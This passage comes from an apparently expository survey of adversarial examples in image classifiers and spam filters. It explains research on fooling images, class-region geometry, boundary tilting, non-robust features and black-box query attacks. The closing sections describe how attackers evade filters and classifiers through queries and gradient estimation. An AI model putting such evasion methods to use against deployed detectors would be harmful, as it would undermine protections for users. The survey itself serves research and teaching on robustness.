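Here aₖₗ is the weight of training example xₗ for class k, and γ sets how quickly the bumps shrink. With no constant term, all scores are near zero far from the data, so the softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved how far an input must be from the data for the probabilities to be within a chosen margin of 1/K. Suppose there are ten classes, γ is 1, and the weights of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. Every class then gets a probability between 9% and 11% at any point more than about 2.64 from all the training examples.

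Small alterations can still fool an RBF network, but it has little confidence in its wrong answers. When digits were altered with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25, Goodfellow's RBF network got 55.4% of them wrong. Its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Low confidence helps only if the system acts on it, and the malware detector had no rule for doing so.

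This caution makes RBF units generalise poorly. If a vertical pen stroke two pixels wide is moved two pixels to the right, it shares no ink with the original, and in pixel distance it is farther from the original than a blank page is. An RBF unit centred on the original would hardly respond to the moved stroke, though a person sees the same digit. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and recall. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, including rubbish, while an RBF unit responds to almost nothing but close copies. The researchers tried to get the benefits of both with deep RBF networks and similar designs, but every model that resisted attack also had a high error on its training data.

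### Confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

Models are not confident about every unfamiliar input. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with images or text that differed from the training data, such as blurred photographs and sketches. The easier it was to tell the new inputs from the training data, the closer the outputs usually came to a constant, which was roughly the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that prediction is 10% for each class.

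Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers. The internal features of unfamiliar inputs tended to shrink as they passed through the network, so the output depended mainly on the network's constant terms. This is consistent with Hein's theorem, which concerns inputs that grow without limit. Kang's images had ordinary pixel ranges, and Kang's theoretical analysis capped the length of the input at 1. Hein's CIFAR-10 network was also less confident on noise (82.5%) than on test photographs (94.9%).

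Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Images made with the fast gradient sign method produced larger internal features than clean digits and moved the outputs farther from the constant, perhaps because the attack aligns the features with the network's weights. Adding speckled noise to photographs of faces made another network predict higher ages. They suggest that this network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The drift towards cautious predictions is therefore an average tendency, and an attacker can search for exceptions.

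### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, carried out such a search with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly picked an image from a collection, changed it at random, and kept the new version for any class in which that version scored higher than the current best. On MNIST, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, images of static that a network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

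High confidence was harder to get on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations of changing individual pixels, the median confidence over the thousand classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. The researchers then evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. This raised the median to 88% in 5,000 generations. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that noise and one gradient step are enough to get confident predictions on small datasets, and that the striking patterns come from the search method. They acknowledged that ImageNet might need the more elaborate search.

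People could not have named the objects in most of these patterns, but many contained a relevant detail, such as the red stitching on a white background in the "baseball". Removing some copies of a repeated detail often lowered the confidence slightly. The network was responding to features that separate baseballs from the other 999 classes, and its training did not require the rest of the ball to be present. Such an image is far from the training photographs in pixel space, but it shares some features with real baseballs, so linear extrapolation into regions without training data explains only part of the confidence.

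Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining with an extra class for fooling images. On MNIST, evolution still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after each of 15 rounds. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the generator's style. It put 45 of 70 pattern images from another website into the fooling class, although people had bred those images to look like recognisable things.

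A class can also extend far beyond real photographs. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual attack by changing images heavily while keeping the model's original label. They attacked the network Inception v3 with changes of up to 80 of the 255 grey levels. With their best method, it kept its original label for about 91% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, though people could hardly classify the results. Three other networks gave the original label to fewer than 5% of the most heavily changed images. This fits Biggio's warning that two models may disagree where neither has data. It may also mean that most of the original object had disappeared, and that Inception v3 kept the label only because the attack was optimised for it.

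Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation was that a classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. They did not measure the size of these regions.

### How much of image space does each class take up?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attempted this measurement. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all valid images that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

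{x in [0, 1]ᴰ such that p(c | x) > 0.9}

D is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample from this set, they started with uniform random noise and followed the gradient that raises the log-probability of c. After each step they clipped the pixels back to the permitted range, and stopped when the confidence passed 90%. They repeated this up to a million times per class and estimated the dimension of the resulting set of images in two ways.

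The participation ratio is based on the variances λⱼ of the cloud along its principal directions:

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one of those ten directions has ten times the variance of each of the other nine, the ratio falls to 3.3.

The two-nearest-neighbour method compares each image's distance to its second-closest neighbour with its distance to the closest. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed to estimate d reliably grows exponentially with d, so the method gives only lower bounds on d for the networks.

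| Network and images | Pixel values | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, natural images | Two-neighbour estimate, network | Two-neighbour estimate, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size room and scene images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
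| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, so Salvatore and colleagues replaced the 90% threshold with a similarity of at least 0.6 between an image and a phrase. The set of images that met this threshold had about the same dimension for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both sets looked like noise. Real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against such phrases, so these sets consist of images that CLIP scores much higher than ordinary photographs.

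The researchers call the gap between networks and natural images "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The samples show that a standard network confidently accepts enormous numbers of images that no person would put in the class. The dimension estimates, however, describe only how the sampled images spread out. Strictly, all these sets have the full 3,072 dimensions on CIFAR-10, since a small enough change to any pixel keeps the confidence above 90%. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the standard network's 3,060. The search apparently had to change the noise so little that its spread stayed nearly the same.

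The comparison also understates the range of images people recognise as cats, because its human side uses only photographs from a dataset. People also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with noise in every pixel, so the images a person would confidently call a cat must vary in many more than 20 directions.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, supports the near-full dimension using a different method. The search started from training images of other classes and stayed within random flat slices of the input space. A flat slice of dimension a and a flat set of dimension b usually meet if a + b is at least D, the dimension of the input space. The smallest slice that reliably contains an image of the class therefore indicates the dimension of the class region. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was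 above 3,000 for every class.

### From large regions to small attacks

Salvatore and colleagues propose that these large regions also explain adversarial examples, a claim that competes with several other explanations of small perturbations. If the cat region fills most of the image space, every photograph of a dog should have a cat image close by. To make this precise, they replaced the region with a randomly placed ellipsoid of dimension d and calculated its expected squared distance from a random point:

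(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance on average. R is the ellipsoid's effective radius, and the remaining term is the amount by which the point overshoots that radius. For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one, compared with 512 between two random points.

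The result depends on the region's size as much as its dimension. With R = 0, the formula gives 512 for every d, so other images are close to a high-dimensional region only if it is also wide. The researchers chose radii between 6 and 30 to match their estimate of the volume of a real network's region. Even then, a squared distance of 50 is much larger than an attack may cover, since changing every CIFAR-10 pixel value by the usual limit of 8/255 gives a squared length of only about 3. The toy model shows how dimension can reduce distance, but it doesn't alone explain adversarial examples.

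The researchers therefore compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust accuracy. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, and the search moved farther from random noise to reach them. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Starting from natural images instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but the same pattern. A smaller comparison on ImageNet also found lower dimensions in more robust networks.

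Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for natural images. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, a few of the lowest-dimensional classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and their samples looked recognisably like a horse, a dog and a deer. Another network had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000 and samples that still looked like noise, yet it reached 43% robust accuracy, so a network can be considerably robust without having anything close to human-like regions.

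The comparison is correlational. The robust networks came from variants of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images that are regenerated as the network changes. This makes the output less sensitive to small changes, which could explain both the higher robust accuracy and the longer search. The distance and the participation ratio also come from the same search. If it ends close to its starting noise, its samples keep the noise's nearly full spread, so the two measures would be somewhat correlated whatever causes adversarial examples. The researchers also left out networks with gradient masking because sampling them would have taken much more computation.

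The 2022 study, which Fort and Ganguli also worked on, found the opposite correlation for random noise and common corruptions such as blur. Networks with higher-dimensional class regions handled these better. Such a region may help when the change to an image is accidental, even if it also gives an attacker more targets. None of the 18 networks was trained explicitly to lower the dimension. A more direct test of the proposed cause would be to train a network to do that without showing it any attacked images, then measure its robust accuracy.

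## Do slightly altered images really lie outside the training distribution?

A small attack usually moves an image off the data manifold, but so does ordinary camera noise. It is harder to tell whether the attack works because it leaves the manifold. Researchers have proposed at least seven explanations since 2013, and their experiments suggest that small attacks exploit more than one kind of error. Some errors depend on directions in which the training images hardly vary, and others depend on patterns that predict the right label in ordinary images.

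### Rare pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but lie close to every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described such a classifier, which sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes every random test, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to each test number.

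Szegedy's suggestion that the errors lie in scattered pockets includes no detailed mechanism, and Tanay and Griffin asked why training would produce such a strange rule. Goodfellow and colleagues also found evidence against the suggestion. As they moved a digit further along the gradient-sign direction, the network's wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of ε, so the errors fill broad regions. Different models also tend to make the same mistake, which scattered pockets would not explain. When a deep maxout network and a linear softmax model both misclassified an altered digit, the linear model chose the deep network's wrong class 84.6% of the time.

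### Is linearity enough?

In Goodfellow's account, the effect of an attack grows with the number of pixels, so larger images should be easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin objected that the classifier's score for an unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each size, with an error rate of 2.7% in both cases. To make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the test digits, they had to change the small images by a Euclidean length of 4.6 and the large ones by 31, or about 0.16 per pixel at either size. High dimension therefore explains why an attack does much more than random noise of the same size, but not why the attack can be so small.

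They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and gave equal weight to all the pixels on the right. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's decision boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

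Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested more directly whether a network is linear around an image. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, they found a way to compute every point at which a straight line through the input space crosses from one linear piece of a ReLU network to the next. The line between an image and its fast-gradient-sign copy crossed many pieces, whereas it would stay within one if the network were linear around the image. On one of the two image collections, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The gradient along the line also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

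These measurements rule out the strict version of the linear account, but as Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge, the argument holds under weaker assumptions. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the aligned change moved the score by 55 times the standard deviation of random changes. If the gradient varied so much along the way that only 60% of the pixel changes still pushed in the intended direction, the other 40% would cancel most of the effect, leaving 11 standard deviations.

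Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attacks than in ordinary ones, so the more robust networks were also more linear. A linear function with a gentle slope is hard to attack, which leaves open why ordinary training produces steep slopes in directions that mean nothing to a person.

### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary between two classes can be tilted. It has to separate the classes where there are data, but it also extends into the empty space around the data, where it can tilt until it lies close to the images.

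Suppose one class has x₁ = 1 and the other has x₁ = −1, while x₂ varies around zero in both with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses x₁ as its score has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each class. If the score is instead x₁ + 20x₂, an example of the first class is misclassified only when x₂ falls below −0.05, which is five standard deviations below zero and happens about three times in ten million. Test accuracy is practically unchanged, but the distance to the boundary falls to 1/√(1 + 20²), or about 0.05.

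Tanay and Griffin proved that tilting a linear classifier's boundary along a direction in which the data vary little can make the classifier arbitrarily easy to attack without affecting its accuracy. They described the strongest adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting, since a classifier can tilt this way to fit a few awkward training examples. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the problem in their support vector machines.

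It is less clear that regularisation helps deep networks in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that dropout, pretraining and averaging several models did not significantly reduce vulnerability, and an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of attacked digits. But none of these methods directly penalises weights in low-variance directions, so the result does not refute the tilting account.

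### Weights that training never corrects

A slope can also remain because nothing in training removes it. In a linear classifier, each training example changes a weight in proportion to the value of the corresponding input. If an input is zero in every training example, its weight stays at its random starting value.

Take a classifier with one input that the data use and 1,600 that they don't. The used input has a trained weight of 2, and each unused input still has its initial weight of 0.1. A data point with a value of 1 on the used input and 0 on all the others has a score of 2. If the attacker lowers every unused input by 0.0125, the score changes by

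1,600 × 0.1 × (−0.0125) = −2

which cancels it exactly. The whole change has a Euclidean length of 0.0125 × √1,600 = 0.5, while an attacker who could change only the used input would have to move it by 1. A random change of length 0.5 in the unused inputs would alter the score by only about 0.05. The shortest attack of all uses both kinds of input and has a length of 0.45, with a movement of 0.4 in the unused directions and 0.2 in the used one.

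Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the data lie in a flat subspace, that ℓ of the d input dimensions are perpendicular to it, and that training adjusts only the first layer. The part of each hidden unit's weights that points out of the subspace then keeps its random initial value. If k of the m hidden units are active for an input x, the gradient outside the subspace almost certainly has a length of at least

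√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the units active and 95% of the directions unused, that is 0.49, however long the training lasts.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a successful attack exists, because the slope might flatten after a short distance. A second theorem therefore constructs an attack from the untrained parts of the weights. Moving any point in the subspace far enough in the same direction changes its label. The distance required is proportional to the network's score at that point, so near the decision boundary it can be much smaller than the input's length.

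The second theorem requires at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d) unused directions. For a network with ten hidden units (m) and CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs (d), that is about 3,640, more than the number of inputs. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation of their proof.

Real images lie only approximately in a flat subspace. On CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, and the other 2,856 share the remaining 5%. Training adjusts the weights only weakly in those 2,856 directions. Ordinary photographs may therefore have both the directions Melamed described, in which training leaves the weights unchanged, and the low-variance directions Tanay and Griffin described.

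The proof also suggests shrinking the weights in unused directions as a defense. A penalty on the squared weights does this, because it shrinks every weight a little at each step and nothing pushes the unused weights back up. If the 1,600 unused weights shrank from 0.1 to 0.01, the attacker would need a change of length 5 in the unused directions instead of 0.5. Starting with smaller random weights has the same effect.

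### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, give a more ambitious account of how the boundary comes to lie so close to the images. They divide training into two phases. In the first, which they call clinging, the boundary quickly moves towards the data manifold until the two almost coincide. In the second, the boundary slowly develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just above the images of one class and just below those of the other. They compare this to hammering a thin sheet of metal into shape.

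On this view, a photograph of a cat can be very close to an image that the network labels guacamole, even though all real pictures of guacamole are far away. The network has divided the empty space on either side of the manifold between the two classes, and the attack moves the cat image a short way into the guacamole region. Because that movement is roughly perpendicular to the manifold, the change looks like noise and doesn't resemble guacamole.

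To test the model, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. They compared ordinary PGD attacks with attacks that could move only along the manifold or only perpendicular to it. Perpendicular attacks needed changes 1–3% larger than unrestricted ones, while attacks along the manifold needed changes several times larger.

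These figures are less striking than they look, because the manifold has far fewer directions to search. If a score is linear and its gradient is spread evenly over all n input directions, an attack confined to k of them has to be √(n/k) times as long. The measured ratios are close to that in two of the three cases:

| Images | Manifold directions | Measured length along the manifold, relative to unrestricted | Expected with an evenly spread gradient |
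|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Only the CIFAR-10 network was more sensitive off the manifold than this simple model predicts. The experiment shows that the networks had not learned to ignore the perpendicular directions. If they had, an attack along the manifold could be as short as an unrestricted one. The experiment gives much less support to the claim that training steepens the slope in those directions, because random weights that training never corrected would produce a similar result.

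The autoencoder also approximates the manifold only roughly. On CIFAR-10, its reconstructions were an average distance of 7.88 from the original images, while an unrestricted attack needed a change of only 0.30.

The evidence that the decision boundary clings to the image manifold is clearest in two- and three-dimensional examples, where the boundary can be plotted. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from the test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs, then levelled off. This fits the two phases, although the distance was already small before training started. Shamir and colleagues left open why one attack often works on several networks.

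### Errors on the manifold itself

If adversarial examples existed only off the data manifold, an attack that stayed on it would find no errors. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested this on data with an exactly known distribution. Each input was a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere it came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

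They then ran a gradient attack that returned each point to its own sphere after every step, so the correct answer never changed. The attack found errors an average of only 0.18 away from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Every point on a sphere has the same density here, so no test based on p(x) could distinguish these errors from ordinary inputs. These errors may well be far from every training example, but so are nearly all new test points in 500 dimensions. An input can therefore be far from all the training examples and still be well within the training distribution.

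Gilmer and colleagues also proved that such errors are unavoidable on this dataset unless the error rate is extraordinarily low. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution falls. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. Even if all the errors are packed into a cap around one pole, the cap reaches nearly to the equator, and most points are close to it. The limit is about 0.10 for an accuracy of 99%. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about two in a million, and even one error in ten million allows only 0.23.

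Much of this may not carry over to photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because images are not spread uniformly over a sphere and may lie near a structured manifold. The attacks on Gilmer's network also found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions. Even in 500 dimensions the errors were not inevitable, since a network with a more suitable design learned to separate the spheres perfectly given unlimited training data.

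For images, the best evidence comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). They generated pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, shears and changes of scale. Because they had written the generator, they knew the manifold exactly. When they attacked the pixels in the usual way and then looked for the closest valid picture of the same letter in the same font, they almost always got the original picture back, which means the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

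Next, Stutz and colleagues attacked the generator's settings instead of the pixels. Every picture this produced was a valid letter with a different position, size or angle, and some of these fooled the classifier too. On handwritten characters and clothing, where they had to learn an approximate generator, the attacks made recognisable changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors, in which the classifier gets a valid input wrong because it hasn't learned the classes well enough.

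### Perturbations that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many small attacks exploit information that is really in the data. They define a feature as any function f that computes a number f(x) from an image x and averages zero over the training distribution. With labels y of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is useful but *non-robust* if an attacker limited to small changes can make that average negative. For example, a feature that measures a faint texture might average 0.3 in cats and −0.3 in dogs. If a change too small to notice can shift the value by 1 in either direction, the texture helps to classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make its average negative in cats and positive in dogs.

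Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. To test whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and made a small adversarial change so that the network gave the image that label.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with, for example, a picture of a dog labelled "cat".
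4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

On CIFAR-10, the new network classified about 63% of the clean test images correctly when the target classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. In another version, each class had a fixed target, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled "cats". A network that relied on the visible object would do worse than guessing, but the new network still got about 44% right. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

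Shamir and colleagues offered a geometric explanation of the same result. In their model, the first network's boundary passes between each original image and its altered copy. The second network is trained only on the altered copies with their new labels, but if its boundary also passes between each copy and its original, it will classify the originals correctly. They argued this from a diagram and did not measure the second network's boundary. They also said their explanation need not contradict Ilyas's.

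Another objection, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training. Li and colleagues made training images that contained only the features used by an ordinary classifier, then trained networks on them in several ways. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, training with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with natural images. Contrastive learning, which teaches a network without labels to match altered versions of the same picture, reached only 7.4% of its accuracy with natural images, compared with 77.5% when the training images contained only robust features.

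This weakens the claim that the features capture something important about cats and dogs. It doesn't invalidate the relabelling experiment, because an attacker only needs a pattern that the target classifier uses, and many classifiers are trained with labels.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect such shortcuts. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves that for some classification problems, any network of a fixed size that classifies the data accurately is also unstable, even though a stable and accurate network of another size exists. In the proof, the accurate network picks up a feature that correlates well with the label but changes under tiny perturbations. The theorem does not show that recognising photographs is one of these problems.

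### The same perturbations slightly bias people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to mislead a group of networks, then showed the pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes made people more likely to choose the attack's target class. A perturbation that affected only the leftover weights of one network would not be expected to influence people.

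In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on the 0–255 scale.

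The effect is a small bias in a forced choice, and people don't mistake the photograph for a cat. But the bias is hard to explain if the perturbations are meaningless. Both studies attacked groups of networks, which probably favours patterns that many visual systems respond to, so an attack on a single network may affect people less.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

More recent explanations place the cause inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons (superposition). This is possible because most images activate only a few features, but the features must share directions, so they interfere with one another. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds just 0.01 to "cat", but raising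 all 50 adds 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels, and an attacker can exploit it at every layer.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 hidden units. They varied how often each feature was active, which controls the amount of superposition, and found that networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In one exception to the general pattern, vulnerability dropped when features were arranged in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

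Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction of cause and effect in ResNet-18, a real image classifier. Sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's internal activity from a few features at a time, worked better on adversarially trained versions of the classifier. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because anything that makes the activity easier to compress could have the same effect. Superposition also can't explain why linear softmax models are vulnerable, because they have no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

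In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute this vulnerability to how ordinary training arranges examples inside the network. They trained networks one layer at a time, controlling the ratio of between-class to within-class distances. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, these networks lost accuracy more slowly under noise and one-step gradient attacks than a conventionally trained network. However, one-step attacks can badly overestimate robustness, and because the method changes both the geometry and the training procedure, it is hard to tell which made the difference. The perceptual-manifold study by Salvatore and colleagues (2026) also offers a geometric explanation, but it attributes the vulnerability to the size of the class regions in the input space.

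### Telling the accounts apart

Two experiments suggest that errors on and off the manifold have different causes. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace of the original 784 dimensions. Starting the first layer with smaller weights made the networks harder to attack in directions outside the subspace, but made almost no difference to attacks within it. Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. More data made the networks more robust to attacks on the manifold, but didn't affect robustness to ordinary pixel attacks. Initial weights that training left unchanged can explain the first result, and the second is expected if on-manifold errors are ordinary mistakes.

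The relabelling experiment also tests whether a perturbation exploits only the accidental weights of one network. If it does, a new network trained on the relabelled images should learn nothing useful about clean ones. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples of this kind. The new network did learn about clean images from their own examples, so both types exist. The superposition account still lacks its decisive test, which would be to reduce superposition in a real classifier without adversarial training and see whether the classifier becomes more robust.

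Most of the explanations can be true together. Near-linear responses let small changes add up, while tilting and uncorrected weights explain why there are slopes along which they do so. Non-robust features explain why networks share some of those slopes, and superposition may explain how the effects grow inside a network. The evidence counts against the claims that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, that networks respond strictly linearly, and that every adversarial example lies off the manifold.

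Whether an altered image lies outside the training distribution can also depend on whether one compares its individual features or their combination. If an attack adds a faint cat texture to a picture of a dog, the dog's shape and the cat texture are each common in the training data, but the combination is rare.

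## How does an attacker find weak regions by querying alone?

An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters can still send it inputs and read the outputs. Each query shows the model's output for only one input, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the attacker has to choose them well. Some systems return a probability for every class, while others return only the most likely class or an accept-or-reject decision. An attack usually needs more queries when the system returns less information.

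### A spammer with a test account

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a spammer who sends messages to a test account to see which ones the filter blocks. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and a penalty for each possible change. The spammer must find the version of the spam that gets through with the lowest total penalty, while keeping the number of queries manageable as the number of features grows. The spammer doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter, and can test messages that no one would write.

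No method is quick against every filter. If a filter accepts only two of all possible messages and the spammer knows one of them, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. Linear filters are much easier. When the features can vary continuously, the search works as follows:

1. Start with the blocked message and change one feature at a time to match the accepted one. At some point the filter's answer flips, so the last feature changed must have some weight.
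2. Adjust that feature until the message lies a known distance from the decision boundary.
3. Measure how far each other feature has to move before the answer flips. The shorter the distance, the larger the weight.
4. Return to the original spam and change only the feature with the most weight for its cost.

Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, which rules out the fine adjustments in steps 2 and 3. Lowd and Meek proved that, for these filters, finding out whether a given word can affect the result is NP-complete, so no one knows a polynomial-time method. A second algorithm works without this knowledge. It starts from the accepted message and treats it as the spam plus a list of changes. It keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If all changes count equally, the final list is at most twice as long as the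 shortest possible.

Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this algorithm on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median search took 261,000 queries and changed 23 words against naive Bayes, and took 119,000 queries and changed 10 words against maximum entropy. With only the 1,000 most common words, the median search took 25,000 and 10,000 queries but changed a few more words. The typical result changed at most 17% more words than the minimum possible, and the worst changed 50% more. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum-entropy runs in which the search never found a first word that affected the filter's decision.

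### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a model returns probabilities, an attacker can measure its gradient instead of calculating it. Raising one pixel value slightly, then lowering it, shows how the score depends on that value. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *ZOO* that this takes a large number of queries for large images. Inception v3 has 268,203 input values, so measuring one full gradient requires 536,406 queries.

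The attackers searched for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged it to fit the image, and updated only 128 of its values at a time. With at most about 384,000 queries per image, they made Inception v3 misclassify 88.9% of 150 photographs. Forcing the model to give a specific wrong label was harder. Getting it to label a confidently recognised bagel as a "grand piano" took about 3.9 million queries, and failed unless the search started with a coarse pattern and gradually refined it.

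Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, saved queries by changing all the pixels at once. They added a random pattern uᵢ to the image, then subtracted it, and compared the two probabilities P of the target class. Repeating this with n patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

(1/2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here σ sets the strength of the patterns. The patterns that raise the probability most get the most weight in the estimate. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step along the sign of the estimate.

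A rough estimate of the gradient can still be useful. Suppose a score is linear with weights of equal size, and the attacker tries 100 patterns on an image with 268,203 pixel values. The estimate will have the right sign for only about 50.8% of the values, but across so many values this small majority adds up. A step based on the estimate changes the score by about 8 times the standard deviation of the change from a random step of the same size. The exact gradient would give 518 times. With n patterns, the estimate gives roughly 0.8√n times, so the same number of queries gives the same advantage over random noise on a large photograph as on a small one.

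Ilyas and colleagues tested attacks on Inception v3 with three levels of access. The attacker had to make the model output a randomly chosen wrong class while changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

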